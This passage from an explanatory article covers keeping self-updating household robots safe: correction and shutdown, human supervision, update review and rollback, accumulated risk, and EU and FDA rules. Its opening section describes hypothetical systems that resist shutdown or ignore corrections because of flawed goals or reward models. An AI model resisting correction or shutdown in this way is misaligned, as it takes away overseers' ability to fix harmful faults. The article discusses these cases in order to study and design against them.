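But the argument works only if the robot accepts corrections to the faults that matter. Suppose it refuses one correction in ten, at random. If people try each correction up to three times, they will fix 999 of every 1,000 faults. Now suppose that one fault makes the robot treat any request to fix it as a mistake. People will never fix that fault by repeating the request, even though the robot might still accept nine-tenths of all corrections.

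Soares and colleagues describe a flaw of this kind. Programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct any bad behaviour by saying they are dissatisfied. The system may learn from them whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist if they try to turn it off to stop it drugging people. It is uncertain about the details of its goal, but not about the mistaken definition that the programmers need to change.

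Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that ordinary programming errors can have a similar effect. In CIRL, the theory behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals by working with her. In Carey's scenarios, the system loses its incentive to follow shutdown commands because of errors in the range of reward functions it can consider. He argues for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions, so that a mistake in the reward model doesn't also prevent people from correcting it.

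Besides the risk that a robot will influence its own corrections, Holtman sees a particular danger in corrections that change the robot's willingness to accept later ones. Suppose the family tells the drinks robot to ignore the toddler's stop requests because he keeps pressing the button for fun. If the robot later mistakes the grandmother's voice for his, it will ignore her too, even when she tells it that it is wrong.

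The claim is therefore plausible for faults that leave the means of correcting the robot intact, but it does not cover faults in those means. Designers can look for such faults by testing whether a robot accepts a change that lowers its current score, including a change to the rules about who may correct it. They would need to repeat the test after each update. If the robot fails the test, a hardware stop and a stored earlier version can still help, provided the robot has not been able to interfere with either.

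## Human supervision of robots and their updates

People can control a learning robot by watching it work and stepping in when it is about to do harm, and by deciding which updates reach it. A supervisor may have less than a second to step in, while a reviewer can spend a week on an update. But a fault the reviewer misses can affect every robot that receives the update, whereas a supervisor's mistake usually affects one household.

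### Watching a robot work

Suppose the grandmother's daughter watches the drinks robot from her office through its camera and can stop it with a button. The robot is moving at 1 m/s when the grandmother steps into its path. If the daughter takes 1.5 seconds to notice, decide and press the button, and the signal takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive, the robot travels 1.7 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 2 m/s² adds 0.25 m, so it stops after almost two metres. A safety filter that reacts in 0.1 seconds would stop it within 35 cm. The daughter could stop it within half a metre only if it moved no faster than about 0.28 m/s.

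Her button is still useful for dangers that develop slowly, such as a robot heading for a room where someone is lying on the floor, but it cannot replace the filter. The European Union's Machinery Regulation likewise requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

The calculation also depends on the daughter paying attention. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. A reliable robot makes the daughter's job harder because it so rarely needs stopping. If the drinks robot makes 20 trips a day and needs stopping once in 2,000 trips, she has to watch for 100 days, on average, to catch one dangerous moment.

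People also come to rely on a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people simulated flying tasks in which an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People who also had to steer and manage fuel missed more of the system's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. In a second experiment, people did much better when watching the gauges was their only task. Neither experiment involved robots, but a daughter who supervises one while doing her own job is in much the same position as the people who had to fly and watch the gauges.

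### How many robots one person can supervise

Instead of having someone watch continuously, designers can have the robot ask for help. One person can then look after several robots. If a robot works for a time $N$ between requests and each request takes the supervisor a time $I$, the largest number of robots that one person can serve is

$$n = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

If each robot works for nine minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can supervise at most ten robots. But this limit assumes that requests never overlap. If each robot independently needs help 10 per cent of the time, then when one asks, there is a 61 per cent chance ($1 - 0.9^9$) that at least one of the other nine already needs help. With five robots, the chance is 34 per cent. Queues would raise these figures, since a robot that is waiting still needs help.

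Zhou and colleagues point out that methods that direct a supervisor's attention or let a robot request clarification can reduce the work of supervision, but don't ensure that help arrives in time. A robot can wait a minute to find out which guest ordered the coffee, but not when it is about to hit someone. Designers should therefore use such requests only for decisions that can wait, and have the robot hold a safe position in the meantime.

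A robot can ask for help only if it recognises that it needs help, so it will not ask about a puddle that is missing from its world model.

### Following an update to release

Reviewing updates suits people better than supervising a robot in motion, because an update has no effect until they decide. If the manufacturer trains a new policy that lets the drinks robot carry two mugs on a tray, the update has to pass several checks before it reaches the grandmother's house.

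Engineers first test an update on a separate copy of the robot's software, so that a failed experiment doesn't affect the working version. They run this copy in simulation and then in a *shadow evaluation*, in which the new policy receives a working robot's camera images and proposes actions while the old policy controls the motors. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes shadow evaluation the first of four steps for releasing an update. It shows where the two policies disagree, but not what the new policy's actions would lead to, because the old policy's actions determine what the camera records next.

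Task success alone is not enough to judge an update. In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, an update to a camera's software leaves a robot's success rate at 96 per cent, but the slowest 1 per cent of its control cycles now take at least 128 milliseconds, up from 72, which exceeds the deadline of 100. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel almost 6 cm further in the extra 56 milliseconds before it reacted. The paper recommends restricting the robot's movement and restoring the previous version without waiting for a collision.

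Engineers then recheck the old constraints. A policy trained to carry trays may have stopped slowing down beside the armchair. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that trains every new policy from the same base on all the data it has selected, so a new policy can lose a skill that an earlier update added. The system therefore tests the earlier skills along with the new ones. During the trial, it tries the new policy first and falls back on the old policy or a scripted movement if necessary. If the new policy fails any requirement, the system keeps the old one. Engineers would need to test the drinks robot's constraints in the same way.

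The safety filter and the failure detectors also need recalibrating. Two full mugs on a tray may spill if the robot brakes at 2 m/s². If engineers limit braking to 1 m/s², the stopping distance from 1 m/s doubles to half a metre, so the filter must act earlier. The tray may also block part of the camera's view. A detector whose threshold was set from 19 successful deliveries with a single mug might sound its alarm on every normal trip, so engineers should set a new threshold from deliveries with the tray. Zhou and colleagues warn that raising a threshold merely to reduce interventions can hide a decline in safety.

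### Approval and release

An update that passes these checks can be considered for release, but passing doesn't authorise anyone to use it around people. Zhou and colleagues separate *acceptance*, which decides whether later versions of the robot build on an update, from *release*, which permits a robot to operate physically under stated conditions. An improvement procedure could accept the tray policy and keep improving it for months while the manufacturer refused to release it to homes with toddlers.

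*RoboLineage* (2026) describes a software agent that helps prepare the release decision. The agent gathers the test results and writes a ticket recommending that operators deploy the policy, hold it, return to an earlier one or collect more data. The ticket also lists the evidence, the risks that should block release, the gaps in testing, the approvals required and the version to return to if something goes wrong. An operator must confirm each deployment and each return to an older version, so the agent cannot switch policies itself.

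The operator can become complacent too. Someone who has approved fifty sound updates in a row may read the fifty-first less carefully, especially if the agent recommends deployment every time. A manufacturer could test its reviewers by occasionally submitting an update with a known fault and counting how many they catch.

The update then goes to a few robots before the rest, which is often called a canary release. A small release usually finds common faults but misses rare ones. If 100 robots use the tray policy for a week, they have a 99 per cent chance of revealing a fault that appears once in 20 robot-weeks, but less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing one that appears once in 1,000.

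Gao and colleagues recommend leaving some robots on the previous release for comparison. They also warn that an improved average can hide a problem with one version of the hardware. Suppose 950 robots have a new gripper and 50 have an old one, and all of them drop 1 per cent of mugs before the update. Afterwards, the robots with new grippers drop 0.5 per cent and those with old ones drop 6 per cent. The average falls from 1 per cent to about 0.8, even though the robots with old grippers drop mugs six times as often as before.

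Gao and colleagues therefore treat the whole configuration as the thing to validate. In their example of a fleet that opens vials, the release record lists the policy's weights, the camera image processing, the controller code, the motor software and the supported hardware versions. It also records the calibration of each robot's camera, tool and force sensor. If caps start to slip after the update, the operators stop the release and take the affected robots out of service.

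### Why restoring old software doesn't restore the robot

A stored earlier version lets engineers quickly undo a bad software update, but not any physical wear the update caused. Suppose the updated tray policy brakes late and hard for a month and wears the robot's brakes. The manufacturer then restores the old policy and its filter, which passed their tests but assume braking of 2 m/s². If the worn brakes now manage only 1.6 m/s², the robot needs 31 cm to stop from 1 m/s instead of 25 cm.

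Zhou and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier policy cannot fix a mechanical fault or changed friction. Gao and colleagues therefore have operators restore the earlier configuration, check the calibration and put the robot through a physical acceptance test before it returns to work. These steps cannot recover a sample that the robot spilled, as they note, or undo a scald.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* notes a further problem, which is that changing a robot's policy leaves the advice stored in its memory unchanged. If the old policy could not grasp an object, the notes may lead the planner to avoid trying, so it never discovers that the new policy can. The paper's system marks such advice for retesting instead of deleting it, since the update may not have fixed the problem. Outdated advice is more dangerous when the robot has lost an ability.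 For example, notes saying that two mugs fit safely on the tray would remain after the manufacturer had withdrawn the only policy that could carry them.

Updates are easier to reverse in simulation than in practice. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) used PyBullet, a physics simulator that can instantly put every object back, to test a system for checking and reversing updates. The system's developers expect recovery to be harder on a physical robot, which may have to move its arm to a safe position while still touching something. They tested only one robot at a time, so their results don't cover an update that has already reached part of a fleet.

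### Admissible evolution

Nguyen and colleagues combine many of these checks in a framework that they call *admissible evolution*. For a robot in state $s_\tau$, they define an admissible region $C(s_\tau)$ that contains the changed states it may move to. The robot may keep an update only if

$$s_{\tau+1} \in C(s_\tau)$$

Five layers of defence define the region. Nguyen and colleagues put the quick, general checks first so that an extreme change fails before anyone spends time simulating it. The last column of the table shows how each layer applies to the tray update.

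| Layer | Purpose | Application to the tray update |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limit how far one update can change the robot | Reject a policy that moves very differently from the present one |
| Verification gate | Try the changed robot in a simulator or learned world model | Run thousands of deliveries in a simulated home |
| Monotonicity | Forbid any loss on protected safety measures | Check that the robot keeps at least its present distance from people |
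| Alignment | Keep the robot's goals tied to what its operators and users want | Check that carrying more drinks hasn't come to outweigh leaving a sleeping baby alone |
| Human envelope | Let people pause learning, return to an earlier version and lock critical parts | Keep the filter locked throughout, and allow withdrawal after release |

The human envelope surrounds the other four layers and is the only one that still works after the robot has adopted an update. Nguyen and colleagues put physical protection beneath all five layers for cases where every check has failed. Their example is SafeFall, which predicts an unavoidable fall and moves the robot to soften the impact. Its developers tested it on a physical full-size humanoid by pulling the robot over with a rope at 3 m/s. SafeFall protects the robot, but a family would also want the robot to fall away from the baby.

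The size of the trust region can depend on how uncertain the robot is. If a technician replaces the drinks robot's gripper, the world model still describes the old one, so the robot should make only small corrections to its grip at first. It can make larger ones as it gathers experience with the new gripper. Because the trust region limits only the size of each update, many updates can still add up to a large change from the robot's starting point.

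Monotonicity is meant to keep updates from eroding safety. An update can improve a robot's overall performance while removing a behaviour that the robot rarely uses but people depend on, such as stopping for someone who has fallen. Nguyen and colleagues call monotonicity largely an open problem and know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces it.

Random variation in scores makes it impractical to reject every update that lowers one. Suppose a robot has 20 protected measures, and an update leaves its true performance on all of them unchanged. Each new score is about equally likely to come out above or below the old one. If the scores vary independently, the chance that none of them falls is roughly one in a million, so a strict rule would reject nearly every harmless update. Engineers would have to allow a small fall. But if they allow 0.2 percentage points a week compared with the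 previous version, the robot could lose 52 points in five years. They can prevent this by comparing every update with a fixed early version, so that the allowance limits the total fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also find that present safeguards mostly overlook the software's description of the robot's body. An outdated description affects the other layers. For example, if the robot's brakes have worn but the description hasn't changed, the verification gate tests the update on a simulated robot with good brakes.

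### How small risks add up

A check on each update limits the risk from that update alone. Over several years, those risks accumulate. If $V_k$ is the event that the robot breaks a safety rule during round $k$, and $\delta_k$ is an upper limit on its probability, then Zhou and colleagues give the limit for $K$ rounds as

$$\Pr(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or} \ldots \text{or } V_K) \leq \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \ldots + \delta_K$$

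Suppose the drinks robot receives an update every week for five years, and each update brings at most a 0.001 chance of a violation before the next update. The probability of at least one violation over all 260 updates is then at most $260 \times 0.001 = 0.26$. If the weekly risks were independent and each exactly 0.001, the probability would be $1 - 0.999^{260} \approx 0.23$. The limit of 0.26 is slightly higher, but it holds even if the risks are related.

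To hold the total to 0.01, the manufacturer would have to limit each update to

$$\frac{0.01}{260} \approx 0.00004$$

which is about one violation in 26,000 robot-weeks. Testing alone could hardly establish this. After $n$ independent trials without a violation, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. The manufacturer would therefore need about 78,000 robot-weeks without a violation, or 1,500 years of operation by one robot. A fleet of 96 would take more than 15 years, and the next update is due in a week. Simulators can run much faster, but their evidence is only as good as their models of floors, brakes and people.

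The manufacturer could reduce the risk from new faults by releasing fewer updates, but this would not reduce the risks of running the robot, which continue between updates. It could also limit retesting to what an update affects, but Zhou and colleagues allow this only while the assumptions behind the older evidence still hold. They also count harm during rejected trials, resets and recovery towards the risk budget, so a robot uses up some of that budget if it scalds someone while testing a policy that it later discards.

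A total probability of 0.01 applies to one robot. If 10,000 households each own one, up to 100 of those robots could be expected to break the rule during the five years.

### Why a reused test gets weaker

A manufacturer that releases an update every week will be tempted to reuse the same acceptance test. Suppose the test consists of 300 simulated trips, and the tray policy comes too close to someone on three of them. Engineers add those three trips to the training data, and the next version passes all 300. The score would be the same whether the policy had learned to keep its distance everywhere or had learned only to handle the living-room layouts in those three trips and still came too close on 1 per cent of trips in other homes.

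A policy that fails on 1 per cent of trips has only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 new trips without a failure, so the test was informative at first. The 5 per cent figure no longer applies once the test's results have shaped the policy. Each decision to keep or reject an update passes on a little information about the test, even if nobody cheats or reads the answers.

Testing every update on new trips solves this problem, but if engineers keep submitting bad policies, one will eventually pass by luck. If each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes is about 64 per cent. Engineers could limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter as attempts increase.

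### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to the *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), a white paper from Pilz, which makes safety equipment. The regulation covers both kinds of supervision. It requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task, remain correctable and make no hazardous changes to their rules as they learn. They must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Records of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale must cover five years. An investigator could use the version records to find out which update a robot was running when it hurt someone.

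The regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines. The stop must work in every operating mode and end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. If the power or the network connection fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding. A humanoid carrying a mug of tea would therefore need a controlled way to come to rest, because it would fall and drop the mug if it simply lost power.

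Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function that alerts a remote person to dangerous situations and lets that person stop the machine or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

Independent assessment is compulsory for some learning systems. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components whose self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. According to CEMA, which represents makers of agricultural machinery, these systems must be validated by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Because the category depends on the safety function, it would include a robot whose safety filter learns but may not include one with a learned policy and a fixed filter. This gives manufacturers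 a practical reason to keep the filter fixed.

A later change to a machine counts as a *substantial modification* only if it affects safety and was "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". It must also create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that calls for new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Weekly retraining that the manufacturer planned may not meet this definition, even if an update makes the robot pass closer to people. The general safety requirements would still apply, but the definition would not by itself trigger a new assessment.

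Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 addresses one problem in learning by requiring developers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation.

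These requirements will reach robots later than lawmakers first planned, and by a different route. A 2026 European Union amendment, known as the Omnibus, delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as some biometric systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems in regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also took machinery out of the group of products to which most of the Act applies directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which should apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 15 and those on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

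Eurogip, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how well they suit machines. Between January 2027 and August 2028, a robot could have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour before the equivalent of Article 14 applied to it. The drinks robot might be exempt from both if it counts as a household appliance that other directives cover.

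### Standards for robots that change

Regulations set requirements for machines, and manufacturers usually rely on technical standards to meet them. The main international standards include ISO 10218 for industrial robots (revised in 2025) and ISO 13482 for personal care robots (first published in 2014). In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that key safety standards had not kept pace with the technology.

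Nguyen and colleagues identify a more basic problem, which is that robot-safety standards assume a machine's behaviour is fixed at certification and provide no clear way to recertify it as it changes. There is also no agreed method for auditing a change afterwards, and it is unclear who is responsible if a behaviour that a robot developed by itself injures someone. Courts can hardly decide who is responsible without a record of the change and a standard to judge it against.

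Nguyen and colleagues propose turning the standards into checks that a program can run on every update. They draw on ShieldAgent, which converts written policies into rules and checks another software agent's actions against them. ShieldAgent detected 90.1 per cent of violations in tests. A version for humanoids would check proposed updates instead of actions. At that rate it would miss about one faulty update in ten, so it could support a human reviewer but not replace one.

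### Approving changes in advance

American regulators have taken a different approach to medical devices that use machine learning. Congress authorised *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods. Any other significant change needs a new review.

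A plan for the drinks robot might allow new routes, better grips and a revised braking figure after each service. It would specify the tests, the acceptable results and the size of the first release for each change, and would exclude any reduction in the minimum distance from people. The Machinery Regulation also treats planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones, but its definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on whether a regulator has approved the plan and its tests.

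The method suits devices with a narrow purpose, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. Its manufacturer can usually say in advance how a better version would perform and test it on new scans. A general household robot might learn to iron, bathe a dog or light a barbecue, and no plan written before its sale would contain tests for all of these. Regulators could still apply the method by letting the robot improve at tasks in the plan and requiring a new review before it takes on others. That would work only if the robot could recognise when a task is new.
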